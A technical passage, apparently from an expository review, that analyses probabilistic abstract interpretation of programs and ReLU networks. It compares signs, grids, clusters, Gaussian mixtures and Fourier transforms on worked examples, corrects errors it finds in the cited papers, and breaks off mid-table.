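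Di Pierro and Wiklicky wanted to use this link to identify a program from noisy observations, which the classical theory can't do because it has to be safe. They considered programs that jump at random between two states. The probability of staying put could be 0, 1/2 or 1 in each state, and the program could start in either state, which makes 18 models. X contained the probability with which each model produces each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten states.

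They then simulated 10,000 runs of a program that always switches, with both starting states equally likely. Without noise, the regression gave a weight of 1/2 to each of the two correct models and 0 to all the others. The correct models' weights fell to 0.48 each with noise of strength 0.01, and to 0.33 with strength 0.1. In the noisiest case, the wrong models had weights between −0.12 and 0.18, so these weights can't be read as probabilities either.

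According to the Gauss-Markov theorem, the least-squares estimate is the best of those that are linear in the data and right on average. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the errors average out to zero. This assumption is reasonable for measurement noise, but it doesn't justify the even spread. In the example, the value 1 is twice as likely as 2 on every run of the program, so more data would not average the difference away.

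### Two processes in parallel

Di Pierro and colleagues applied the method to a scheduling problem, asking whether it is worth running two processes, A and B, in parallel. A always takes three steps, and B has to start again if A finishes first. B has n states, the last of which means "finished". At each step, B moves to the next state or jumps straight to the last one, with equal probability.

The abstract version of B has only two cells, "unfinished" and "finished". For n = 5 there are four unfinished states. From three of them, B remains unfinished with probability 1/2, and from the fourth it always finishes. If all four are equally likely, B remains unfinished with probability 3/8, and the abstract process uses 3/8 at every step.

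| States of B | Mean steps, exact | Mean steps, abstract | Finished within 3 steps, exact | Finished within 3 steps, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.875 | 1.600 | 0.875 | 0.947 |
| 10 | 1.996 | 1.800 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| 25 | 2.000 | 1.920 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 1.980 | 0.875 | 0.879 |

(The original table has 0.8750 for the last two figures in the last column, but the two-cell matrices give the values shown here.)

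Based on a worst-case analysis, one would not run them in parallel, since B can take almost 100 steps when it has 100 states. But this safe answer is nearly useless here, because B finishes within three steps about 88 percent of the time. The two-cell version comes very close to this figure.

The abstract process always errs by finishing too early, though, because the even spread gives the last unfinished state as much weight as the first. B always starts in the first state and rarely reaches the last unfinished one. With 100 states this hardly matters, but with five the abstract process gives a 0.053 risk of not finishing in time, when the true risk is 0.125.

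### Which average?

"Average case" here means an average over the values in a cell, with every value weighted equally. Di Pierro and colleagues state this assumption in an example where a branch that depends on whether x is even becomes a random choice with probabilities of 1/2, "provided we assume that the value of x is uniformly distributed".

If the assumption is wrong, the abstract result can be too high or too low. In the example with four values, the cell totals (0.6, 0.4) allow any division of the 0.6 between the values 1 and 2, so the true probability of ending up in the first cell can be anything from 0 to 0.6. The abstract result is 0.3 in every case, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

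If the input distribution is known, there is an obvious remedy. Instead of spreading each cell's probability evenly, we can spread it in the proportions of that distribution. In p, the values 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, so they get 2/3 and 1/3 of their cell. The values 3 and 4 get 3/4 and 1/4 of theirs. Call this new map G. The abstract step becomes

```
A' F G =  2/3  0
          1/3  1
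```

and takes (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), which is correct. This works for any step f and any cells. Abstracting p and then spreading it with G gives back p itself, so G A p = p and

(A' F G)(A p) = A' F p.

The right-hand side is the true distribution over the output cells. G is no longer the ordinary pseudo-inverse, but if every value has a positive probability, it is still a least-squares solution, with each value's squared error divided by that value's probability.

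The result is exact for only one step, and only for p and distributions with the same proportions inside each cell. Running f again changes nothing, because f leaves 1, 3 and 4 unchanged and the value 2 no longer occurs, so the first cell's true probability stays at 0.4. But the matrix A' F G moves another third of it to the second cell, which leaves 0.27. With the even spread, the first cell's probability after two steps is 0.15.

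The problem also arises with uniform inputs. If all four values start with a probability of 1/4, the even spread is right for the first step, and the true and abstract probabilities of the first cell are both 0.25. After the second step, the true probability is still 0.25, but the abstract one is 0.125, because the first step removed all the probability from the value 2 and the next even spread puts half of the cell's probability back there. To make the second step exact, G would have to use the proportions of the true distribution after the first step, which is (0.4, 0, 0.5, 0.1) for p. The cells are meant to avoid calculating that full distribution.

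## Carrying a distribution through the layers of a network

In the grids paper, Zhang and Wiklicky apply the formula f# = A' F A+ separately to each layer's weighted sums and ReLU and chain the results, so only the probabilities of the cells pass from one step to the next. They demonstrate this on the example network, first with integer inputs and then with real-valued ones.

### The first layer with integer inputs

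Suppose x1 and x2 are integers from −3 to 3, and all seven values are equally likely. With the cells "negative", "zero" and "positive", each input has the distribution (3/7, 1/7, 3/7).

The layer adds the inputs, so calculating its output requires a distribution over pairs of signs. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of the two separate probabilities. For example, both inputs are negative with probability 3/7 × 3/7 = 9/49. The tensor product of the two distributions, written (3/7, 1/7, 3/7) ⊗ (3/7, 1/7, 3/7), lists all nine products.

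The two hidden neurons compute the same sum, so one number describes both. The lifted map for this step is a matrix with 49 columns, one for each pair of inputs, and 13 rows, one for each sum from −6 to 6.

A+ spreads the probability of each pair of input signs evenly over the pairs of numbers with those signs. Di Pierro and colleagues note that the pseudo-inverse of a tensor product is the tensor product of the pseudo-inverses, so the matrix for one input is enough to build the matrix for two. With one input, each of the three negative numbers gets 1/3 of the probability of "negative". With two inputs, each of the nine pairs of negative numbers gets 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9 of the probability of "both negative".

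On the output side, A' adds up the probabilities of all the negative sums and of all the positive ones. Zhang and Wiklicky give only the final totals, but counting pairs is enough to fill in the whole table. Each entry is the probability that x1 + x2 is positive, given the signs of the inputs:

| | x2 negative | x2 zero | x2 positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1 negative** | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **x1 zero** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
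| **x1 positive** | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

In the classical table for adding signs, the two corners with mixed signs contain "any". Here they contain 1/3, because three of the nine pairs with a positive x1 and a negative x2 have a positive sum: (2, −1), (3, −1) and (3, −2). Of the other six pairs, three sum to zero and three have a negative sum.

Weighting the entries by the probabilities of the input cells gives a positive sum with probability 9/49 + 6/49 + 1/3 · 18/49 = 21/49, or 3/7. The sum is negative with probability 3/7 and zero with probability 1/7. The abstract ReLU then moves the probability of "negative" to "zero", so each hidden neuron is positive with probability 3/7 and zero with probability 4/7. These probabilities are exact, since 21 of the 49 pairs of inputs have a positive sum.

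The published calculation stops after this layer, but it is easy to extend to the output layer, which computes ReLU(h1 + h2). The output is positive if both hidden neurons are positive and zero if both are zero, so it is positive with probability 3/7, which is also exact.

### Real inputs

If the inputs can be any real numbers between −3 and 3, the matrices need infinitely many rows and columns. Zhang and Wiklicky treat them as limits of finite matrices and find that both hidden neurons are positive with probability 1/2 and zero with probability 1/2.

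These numbers can be derived by making the spacing between input values finer. With n positive and n negative values for each input, there are n² pairs with a positive x1 and a negative x2. The sum is zero in n of them and positive in half of the rest, so the share with a positive sum is (n − 1)/(2n). This share is 1/3 for the integers, where n = 3, and rises to 0.483 for a spacing of 0.1 and 0.498 for a spacing of 0.01. In the limit, a sum of exactly zero has probability 0 and the share is 1/2. The overall probability of a positive sum is n/(2n + 1), which also rises to 1/2, from 3/7 for the integers.

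### What the input cells leave out

Both results depend on the assumed input distribution. Suppose x1 is always 3 and x2 is always −1, so the hidden neurons are always 2 and the output is always 4. The analysis puts all the probability in the cell "x1 positive, x2 negative" and, with integer inputs, gives a positive output a probability of 1/3. If the inputs are always 1 and −3 instead, the output is always zero, but the analysis still gives 1/3 because these inputs fall in the same cell.

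Assuming independence can cause a separate error. Suppose x1 is still evenly distributed over the seven integers, but x2 is always −x1. Each input has the same distribution as before, so the tensor product is unchanged and the analysis again gives 3/7, even though the sum is always zero. If we replace the tensor product with the true joint probabilities of the signs, the mixed pairs have a total probability of 6/7, and the analysis gives 1/3 · 6/7 = 2/7. The remaining error comes from assuming that values are spread evenly within each cell.

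The theory doesn't require the inputs to be independent. The tensor product of two variables' vector spaces contains every joint distribution of those variables, including those in which one variable determines the other. But a joint distribution is a tensor product of two distributions only when the variables are independent. For dependent inputs, the analysis needs the probabilities of the joint cells, which Zhang and Wiklicky estimate from the training images in their experiment with digits.

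### Abstracting each layer separately

According to Proposition 1 of the grids paper, the abstract transformer of a composition of functions is the composition of their abstract transformers. The layer-by-layer method depends on this proposition, which the paper does not prove and which is false in general.

To see why, take two layers with lifted maps F1 and F2. Let A, A' and A'' be the abstraction maps for the input, the hidden layer and the output. Abstracting the whole network at once gives

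A'' F2 F1 A+

while abstracting each layer and multiplying the results gives

A'' F2 (A'+ A') F1 A+

The extra factor A'+ A' adds up the probability in each hidden cell and spreads it evenly across that cell. It is a projection and equals the identity only if every hidden cell contains a single value.

A network with one neuron per layer is enough for a counterexample. Let the input x be 1 or 2 with equal probability, the hidden value be h = x + 1, and the output be ReLU(h − 1). Then h is 2 or 3, and the output is always positive. Suppose the abstraction groups the hidden values 1, 2 and 3 into one positive cell. The first abstract layer correctly puts all the probability in this cell. The second spreads it evenly over the three values, and since h = 1 gives an output of zero, the computed probability of a positive output is only 2/3.

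Leaving 1 out of the cell would avoid this error, because no input produces that value. But determining which hidden values can occur requires running the first layer on all the inputs, and even then those values may not be equally likely.

The proposition does hold in some useful cases. One is when the abstraction is complete for the second step, because all the values in each hidden cell lead to the same output cell. ReLU has this property with sign cells, because it turns every negative number into zero and leaves every positive number positive. The output neuron of the example network has it too, since the sum of two positive numbers is positive. The layer-by-layer result for that network is therefore exact. The composition is also exact if the first layer distributes its results evenly within each hidden cell.

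Errors can arise even if the input distribution is uniform, as with the repeated step on four values, and they can build up in a deep network. Suppose every layer has one neuron that subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, and the input is an integer from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely. The cells in every layer are {0} and {1, …, 10}. After each layer, one more of the ten starting values has reached zero, but the abstract version moves a tenth of the remaining positive probability to zero each time.

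| Layers | Probability of a positive value, exact | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

After five layers, the positive values are all between 1 and 5, but the analysis still spreads their probability up to 10.

### When to abstract

Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky, in *Probabilistic Semantics and Program Analysis*, avoid the composition error in one of their examples by abstracting only the final result. The example program simulates the Monty Hall game. A prize is behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks one. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different door that has no prize behind it, and the contestant can then keep the original choice or switch.

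The version in which the contestant switches has 243 possible configurations, each consisting of the prize's door, the contestant's door, the host's door and a line of the program. Di Pierro and colleagues follow the exact distribution over these configurations until the program ends, and only then divide the final states into "right door" and "wrong door". Switching wins with probability 2/3, the correct answer, and staying wins with probability 1/3.

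Using these two cells one step earlier, just before the contestant switches, would be a mistake. At that point, the contestant has the wrong door with probability 2/3. The even spread distributes this over all 18 combinations of doors in which the guess is wrong, including some that can't occur because the host has opened the contestant's own door or the one with the prize. Switching wins in 9 of the 18, so its calculated probability of winning falls to 1/3, the same as for staying. The error arises because the two cells discard the link between the host's choice and the location of the prize, on which the advantage of switching depends.

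Abstracting only at the end means following the exact distribution through all of a network's layers, which is possible for some networks. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) compute the exact output distribution of a ReLU network if the input densities are piecewise polynomial. For other feedforward networks, they compute upper and lower bounds on the output distribution by approximating the network with ReLU networks.

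The example network is simple enough to do this by hand. For real inputs that are uniform on [−3, 3], the density of the sum s = x1 + x2 is (6 − |s|)/36, a triangle with its peak at zero. Since y = 2 · max(0, s), the probability that the output exceeds a number t between 0 and 12 is

P(y > t) = (12 − t)²/288.

This gives 1/2 for t = 0, as before, and 1/8 for t = 6. Sign cells in the hidden layer give 1/4 for t = 6 because they spread the probability of a positive sum evenly between 0 and 6. This puts half of that probability above 3, although large sums are rarer than small ones.

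### Links between hidden neurons

The inputs of the example network are independent, but its hidden neurons are always equal. In the joint distribution over their signs, both are positive with probability 3/7 and both are zero with probability 4/7.

Suppose we stored a separate distribution for each neuron and multiplied them, as we did for the inputs. The outcome "h1 positive, h2 zero" would then have a probability of 3/7 · 4/7 = 12/49, although it can't occur. The reverse outcome is also impossible and would have the same probability, so almost half of the total probability would be on impossible outcomes. The output is positive whenever at least one hidden neuron is, so the probability of a positive output would be 33/49, or 0.67, instead of 0.43.

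Even a joint distribution over signs doesn't record how the values within a cell depend on each other. How much this matters depends on the next layer and on which pairs of values the cells contain. Zhang and Wiklicky's matrix has one row for each sum, so its positive cell contains only the six pairs from (1, 1) to (6, 6). This works because the two neurons are copies of each other. For two neurons with different weights, the obvious choice would be all 36 pairs of integers from 1 to 6. The table shows the probability of a positive output for three output neurons, with integer inputs.

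| Output neuron | Exact | Six equal pairs | All 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(h1 + h2) | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| ReLU(h1 + h2 − 6) | 0.122 | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| ReLU(h1 − h2) | 0 | 0 | 0.179 |

The second neuron is positive only when x1 + x2 is at least 4, which holds for 6 of the 49 input pairs. Both versions of the cell overestimate this fraction. The third neuron is always zero. Interval analysis also failed to prove this, but its result was true, while the probability of 0.179 is wrong.

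Di Pierro and colleagues suggest recording extra quantities, such as the difference between two variables. If the cells included the sign of h1 − h2, the last row would be exact even with all 36 pairs. With many neurons, though, someone would have to choose which differences to record.

Zhang and Wiklicky's example of a convolutional layer also involves dependent neurons. Such a layer moves a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Their input has 4 by 4 pixels, and their filter covers 2 by 2 pixels and subtracts the right-hand column from the left-hand one, which is a simple way to detect vertical edges. It fits in nine positions, so there are nine outputs. Each pixel is positive or negative with probability 1/2, and each output after the ReLU is positive or zero with probability 1/2. (They describe the pixels as uniformly distributed over all real numbers.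 No such distribution exists, but a uniform distribution on [−1, 1] gives the same result.)

These are nine separate distributions, and the outputs aren't independent, because neighbouring positions share two pixels. Let s1, s2, s3 and s4 be the sums of the top two pixels in each column. The first output in the top row is positive if s1 > s2, and the second if s2 > s3. If all the pixels are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], the six possible orders of s1, s2 and s3 are equally likely. Both outputs are positive in only one of these orders, so the probability is 1/6, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/4. All three outputs in the row are positive with probability 1/24, compared with 1/8 from multiplication. Computing the distribution of a later layer that combines these outputs would therefore require their joint distribution.

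### How the number of cells grows

Joint distributions quickly become too large to store. With three possible signs for each neuron, the distribution for n neurons has 3^n entries, which is 9 for two neurons and about 3.5 billion for 20. After the ReLU no neuron is negative, so 20 neurons have only 2^20 combinations, or about a million. But the abstract transformer between two such layers has a column for each combination before the step and a row for each one after it, so it has about 1.1 trillion entries.

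Di Pierro and colleagues acknowledge that tensor products lead to a "combinatorial explosion" and hope that abstraction will control it. Abstraction works well for their factorial program, which has only two variables, but a wide network has many. Replacing seven integers per neuron with three signs reduces the number of combinations for 20 neurons from 7^20, or about 8 · 10^16, to 3^20, but the number still grows exponentially with the width of the layer.

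The weighted sums are harder to handle than ReLU. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its abstract transformer for a whole layer is a tensor product of identical 3 by 3 matrices, which a program can apply one neuron at a time. The weighted sums mix all the inputs, so their transformer cannot, in general, be applied one neuron at a time.

Separate distributions for 20 neurons would need only 60 numbers but would introduce the errors above. Di Pierro and colleagues also tested a compromise for ordinary programs. For each variable in turn, it records the remainder on division by 4 together with whether each of the other variables is even or odd. In their program that sets x to 2y, the loss is 1.50, between the figures for separate and joint tracking. But for two variables the compromise needs 16 numbers, as many as joint tracking, and for three it needs 48 instead of 64. (The paper gives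 24, which doesn't match its own formula.) For n variables the compromise needs 2n · 2^n numbers, so the count also grows exponentially.

Filling in the matrices also adds computation, because each entry is a share of an input cell. With 20 integer inputs from −3 to 3, the cell in which all of them are positive contains 3^20 combinations. Checking every combination in every cell would mean running the layer on all 7^20 possible inputs, which is the exhaustive test the analysis is supposed to replace. Zhang and Wiklicky's grids and clusters avoid this by running the layer on only one point per cell. In the version with clusters, they use the centre of each cluster and move all of the cluster's probability to wherever the layer sends that point.

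## Choosing the cells: grids, clusters and fitted densities

Besides signs, Zhang and Wiklicky consider zonotopes, square grids, two kinds of clusters and three kinds of fitted curves. The choice determines what the analysis stores between layers, how much work each layer takes and where the errors come from. The example network is a simple test of these choices. When its real inputs are uniform on [−3, 3]², its output is positive with probability 1/2 and exceeds 6 with probability 1/8. Sign cells gave the first probability correctly but gave 1/4 for the second.

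### Zonotopes

In the grids paper, Zhang and Wiklicky use an example from AI2. The layer computes f(x1, x2) = (2x1 − x2, x2), followed by ReLU. The input region is a hexagonal zonotope with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 2). Four inputs in this region are equally likely: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The hexagon contains seven points with integer coordinates, so the map A copies the four probabilities into a list of seven and puts zeros in the other three places.

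This A keeps the four probabilities separate, so its pseudo-inverse is its transpose, which copies them back. Zhang and Wiklicky use a matrix whose entries are all 1/4. It gives the right answer for their uniform distribution, but it turns every other distribution into the uniform one. If the input is certain to be (0, 1), the transpose returns (1, 0, 0, 0) and their matrix returns (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). That would be the correct round trip for an abstraction that puts all four points in a single cell, but the probability of that cell is always 1, so there would be nothing left to measure.

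Their treatment of ReLU has a similar slip. It states that ReLU merges two points if they agree in their second coordinate. In the example, the layer leaves (0, 1) and (1, 1) unchanged, so they remain different points even though they agree in that coordinate. Two points merge only if their outputs agree in every coordinate.

A zonotope is useful for enclosing every possible outcome, but it doesn't represent how probability is distributed inside it. Zhang and Wiklicky conclude that other domains suit their purpose better.

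### Grids

A grid keeps the number of points finite by allowing only multiples of a small step. With a step of 0.01, the hexagon contains 30,301 points. The linear part of the layer maps this hexagon to one with twice the area, which contains 60,401 points.

A linear layer does not always match the grid points before and after it one to one, although Zhang and Wiklicky argue that every linear map of the plane is bijective and that the same holds on the grid. If it did, the layer would leave the list of probabilities unchanged. But this layer has 30,301 input points and 60,401 possible output points, so it can't reach them all. Measured in grid steps, the two new coordinates add up to 2x1, which is always even, so the map misses every second point in a chessboard pattern. Other layers merge points. The first layer of the example network, for instance, sends both (1, −1) and (0, 0) to (0, 0).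 With a weight like 0.37, which is more typical of a trained network, most grid points land between grid points and the analysis has to round them.

The fine grid is only the starting point. Zhang and Wiklicky divide it into squares with sides of 1, each with 100 by 100 points, and store one total per square. This reduces 490,000 points to 49 squares. (They give the range as −3 to 3, but seven squares per side need a range of 7, such as −3.5 to 3.5.)

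Squares locate the values much better than signs do. If we divide [−3, 3]² into 36 unit squares and use cells of the same size in the hidden layer, with a separate cell for zero, the analysis gets both test probabilities right. This works because the input is uniform and the output exceeds 6 exactly when the hidden values exceed 3, and 3 is a boundary between cells. An output threshold of 7 would fall inside a cell and bring back the composition error.

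### Running only the centre of each square

Zhang and Wiklicky count 490,000 calculations for F and 49 for f#, because they run the layer only on the centre of each square. This takes much less computation than calculating A' F A+, but it gives a different map, A' F K, where K is the matrix that puts all of a cell's probability on its centre.

Like the pseudo-inverse, K leaves the cell totals unchanged when we go from totals to points and back. But going from points to totals and back, K A, concentrates probability at the centres, so it is not an orthogonal projection and the result is no longer the closest approximation.

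Sign cells with integer inputs illustrate the difference. The cells {1, 2, 3} and {−3, −2, −1} have centres 2 and −2. For a positive x1 and a negative x2, the shortcut computes 2 − 2 = 0 and returns "zero" with certainty, although the sum is positive for 1/3 of the pairs and negative for another 1/3.

Smaller cells reduce the error, but slowly. With 36 squares, the centres have a positive sum in 15 squares, so the shortcut gives a positive output a probability of 0.417. Only three centres have a sum above 3, which gives a probability of 0.083 for an output above 6. The error in the first probability comes from the six squares whose centres lie on the line x1 + x2 = 0. With n squares per side, the shortcut gives a positive output a probability of (n − 1)/(2n), so reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many squares.

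*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of shortcut for functions in general. Roughly, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If every point moves to its nearest centre, it is exactly the average distance from a point to its centre. For a uniform distribution over unit squares, the root-mean-square version is 0.41.

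Applying a function multiplies this distance by at most the largest factor by which the function stretches lengths. For the example network that factor is 2√2, so the output distribution from the 36 centres is within 1.15 of the true one, on a scale from 0 to 12. This limits the average error in the output values, but it puts no useful limit on the error in a rule that ends in "then y > 0", because a tiny shift can move an output across 0.

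For n inputs and cubes of side h, the distance is h·√(n/12), and the number of cubes grows exponentially with n. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore place their points where most of the probability is, instead of dividing the whole space finely. Their largest test has ten dimensions. *discretize_distributions*, a Python tool presented in a 2025 paper of that name, places points the same way for Gaussian mixtures, with certified error bounds.

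### Clusters

In the follow-up paper, Zhang and Wiklicky let the data determine the cells. The paper has no experiments, and its worked examples all use a single affine layer (weighted sums plus a bias) without ReLU.

The first method, k-means clustering, starts with k arbitrary centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points (their centroid), and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The analysis stores the k centroids and the total probability of each cluster, and applies the layer only to the centroids. In effect, this tests the network on k representative inputs and weights each result by the probability of its cluster.

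For the hexagon with a uniform distribution and k = 2, the clusters are the two halves divided by the line x1 + x2 = 3. Their centroids are (11/18, 29/18) and (25/18, 43/18), and the layer from the zonotope example maps them to (−7/18, 29/18) and (7/18, 43/18).

An affine map takes the mean of a set to the mean of its image, so the new points are the centroids of the transformed halves, contrary to Zhang and Wiklicky's remark. But the nearest centroid changes for some points. In the new coordinates u and v, the border between the two halves is the line u + 3v = 6, while the points equidistant from the two new centroids lie on u + v = 2. Running k-means again on the new shape would therefore assign some points differently.

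Centroids no longer work with ReLU, because applying ReLU to a cluster's centroid can give a different result from averaging the cluster's points after ReLU. For example, the points −1 and 1 have centroid 0, which ReLU leaves at 0, but ReLU maps the points themselves to 0 and 1, whose mean is 1/2. In the hexagon example, ReLU turns the first coordinates of the two centroids into 0 and 0.39, while the true means after ReLU are 0.19 and 0.58.

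The effect on rules is worse. After ReLU, the first coordinate is positive for 1/3 of the inputs in the first cluster and 2/3 of those in the second, but the centroids imply that it is never positive in the first and always positive in the second. The overall probability is 1/2 either way, so comparing overall probabilities would not reveal these errors.

The same thing happens in the example network. Two clusters can split the input square into halves with centroids (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), where the outputs are 0 and 3. The estimated probability of a positive output is then correct, but the rule "if x1 > 0, then y > 0" appears to have a confidence of 1 instead of 3/4. Using four clusters, one for each quadrant, makes the probability estimate worse. Only the centroid (1.5, 1.5) gives a positive output, so the estimated probability of a positive output falls to 1/4.

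### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture also includes some information about each cluster's shape. It describes a distribution as a weighted sum of bell curves, each with a mean μ, a weight w and a covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. A point can belong partly to several curves, and the fitting procedure alternates between estimating these shares and updating the curves.

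An affine layer f(x) = Wx + b takes a Gaussian to another Gaussian, exactly:

μ becomes Wμ + b, Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and w stays the same.

Zhang and Wiklicky give this formula but misapply it. They start with two Gaussians at the k-means centroids, with variances of 1/81 in both directions, and treat the pair of variances as if it were a vector. Their result is (1/81, 1/81) again. For their layer, the formula actually gives

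```
WΣWᵀ = 1/81 ·   5  −1
               −1   1
```

so the variance of the first coordinate is five times as large as printed, and the two coordinates are now correlated.

The assumed variances are also too small. Each half of the hexagon has a variance of 41/324 in both directions, about ten times the assumed 1/81, and a covariance of −1/81. The table shows how much this matters for the first cluster, where the first coordinate after the layer is positive 1/3 of the time.

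| Covariance used for the first cluster | Probability of a positive first coordinate |
|---|---|
| as printed after the layer | 0.0002 |
| assumed variances, correct formula | 0.059 |
| actual covariance of the half, correct formula | 0.319 |

With the right covariance, then, a bell curve comes close to the true answer for half a hexagon, where the centroid gave 0.

### Gaussians after ReLU

Zhang and Wiklicky have no rule for passing a Gaussian through ReLU. The result is not Gaussian, since all the probability below zero collapses onto the single value 0. But its mean has a simple formula. If X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

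E[ReLU(X)] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) contains a short derivation: write X as μ + σZ, note that X is positive when Z exceeds −μ/σ, and integrate over that part. The formula goes back to Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton, according to *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026).

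The next layer also needs the covariances between neurons. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) derives them exactly and gives formulas for the exact mean and variance of the output of a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Thompson and McCrory checked the formulas on a network with 12 hidden neurons that estimates the condition of lithium-ion batteries. The gap between the formulas and random sampling shrank in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, as it should if the formulas are correct.

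Deeper networks require an approximation, because the second layer's weighted sums are no longer Gaussian. At each layer, moment matching replaces them with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. If the example network's inputs are Gaussian with the same mean (0) and variance (3) as the uniform ones, x1 + x2 has a variance of 6. An exact calculation then gives a positive output with probability 1/2 and an output above 6 with probability 0.110, close to the 0.125 for uniform inputs. If a Gaussian replaces the hidden layer, the two probabilities become 0.753 and 0.079. The replacement puts a quarter of its probability below zero, where the hidden neurons never are, and far too little at zero, where they are half the time. The confidence of a rule about "y > 0" can therefore be far off even when the mean and variance are exactly right.

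*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) extended exact moment matching of each layer to several other activation functions and to residual networks, in which some values bypass a layer. On random networks with widely spread inputs, the errors of three older approximations were typically 33, 340 and 2,000 times as large as those of the exact method. These figures compare each result with the best-fitting Gaussian, so they exclude the error from assuming a Gaussian.

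Kuang and Lin also built a network on which their method fails. Its hidden value is 0 or 2, with equal probability, and its output is some number α if the hidden value exceeds 3 and zero otherwise. The output is therefore always zero. But the matching Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 1, so it exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, and the error in the output grows with α without limit. Two cells, one for each hidden value, would have given the right answer. The method also doesn't cover softmax, so it doesn't cover the attention layers of transformers.

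Using more Gaussians or tracking more statistics can reduce the error. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) treats Gaussian mixtures exactly, but it has to handle each combination of on and off neurons separately. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks statistics of each layer beyond the mean and covariance. Its guarantee holds on average over the random weights of very wide networks, so it doesn't carry over to a particular trained network.

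### Fitted density curves

Clusters and grids store probabilities for groups of points. Zhang and Wiklicky also propose fitting a curve y(x) to the probabilities and storing its coefficients. The curve can be a polynomial or a sum of radial basis functions, which are bumps whose height depends only on the distance from a centre. For polynomials, the coefficients come from least squares, the same regression that links abstraction to the pseudo-inverse.

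Their example has 13 values between 0.1 and 6.4, each with a probability, though the probabilities add up to only 0.495. They fit three bumps of the form e^(−(x − c)²), try all 286 ways of choosing three of the values as centres, and report 0.5, 3 and 6 as the best choice. The printed heights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, but the probabilities at these centres are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.03, so the printed curve is ten times too high. An exhaustive search also takes much more computation as the number of values grows, since 1,000 values would give about 166 million choices of three centres.

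A layer f changes the curve y(x) to y(f⁻¹(x)), so the height at x is the old height at the point that f sends to x. With f(x) = 2x + 1, the bumps move to 2, 7 and 13 and become twice as wide. This formula is correct for the probabilities of separate points. For a density, where probability is the area under the curve, the wider bumps double the total probability, so the height must also be multiplied by 1/2. In several dimensions the factor is 1/|det W|, where |det W| is the factor by which the layer scales volumes.

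The larger problem is f⁻¹, which exists only if the layer never maps two points to the same output. ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, and a layer with fewer neurons than inputs also has to merge points. In the example network, even the first weighted sums have no inverse. All the probability ends up on the line where both sums are equal, and ReLU then moves half of it to a single point. No density over the plane can represent either result.

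### The Fourier transform

The last option is to store the Fourier transform of the distribution, which statisticians call its characteristic function. It is the average of e^(itX), as a function of a frequency t. (Zhang and Wiklicky use the opposite sign for t.) The transform of their first bump is

0.8 · √π · e^(−t²/4) · e^(0.5it).

They print e^(−t/4) for the third factor and omit the fourth, the only one that contains the centre 0.5. Without these factors, all three bumps would be centred at zero. They conclude that the transform may be a poor choice here because it turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian and captures nothing new.

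But the transform is easy to pass through a layer. If X has the transform φ(t), then WX + b has the transform e^(it·b) φ(Wᵀt). This needs no inverse of W and no volume factor, so it works even when the layer maps different points to the same output. Zhang and Wiklicky's general formula leaves out the bias because it only rescales the frequency. The transform also exists for distributions without a density.

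ReLU is possible too. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (2022) introduced the approach for fixed weights and random inputs. Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, adapted it to networks with random weights and a fixed input. The transform after ReLU is

½ · {1 + φ(t) + i·(H(t) − H(0))},

where H is the Hilbert transform of φ, an integral that separates the contributions of positive and negative values. The formula includes the probability that collapses onto zero. For the example network, each input has the transform sin(3t)/(3t), the sum has its square, and the formula then gives the exact distribution of the hidden value.

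Thompson and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a Gaussian approximation loses by comparison. For a layer of 128 neurons, the largest error in the probability of any event averaged 0.017 over the test inputs and was 0.064 for the worst input. The errors were greatest where training data was scarce, and they grow with depth.

Their exact result assumes that the neurons are independent, so that the transform of a sum is the product of the separate transforms. When the input is fixed, independent random weights make the neurons independent. In a trained network with random inputs, the neurons share those inputs, so the analysis needs a joint transform with one frequency per neuron. Storing that transform on a grid of frequencies again takes space that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

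### The domains compared

The last two columns show the results of applying each domain to the example network, where the exact probabilities are 0.500 and 0.125. The Gaussian row uses Gaussian inputs, and the Fourier row treats the two identical hidden neurons as one.

| Domain | What it stores | Work for each layer | Main source of error | y > 0 | y > 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | probability of each combination of signs | all points in each cell | even spread over large cells | 0.500 | 0.250 |
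| Zonotope | a region | a few matrix operations | no probabilities | – | – |
| Grid, even spread (36 squares) | probability of each square | all points in each square | uneven distribution within squares | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Grid, centres only (36 squares) | probability of each square | one point per square | squares that cross a boundary | 0.417 | 0.083 |
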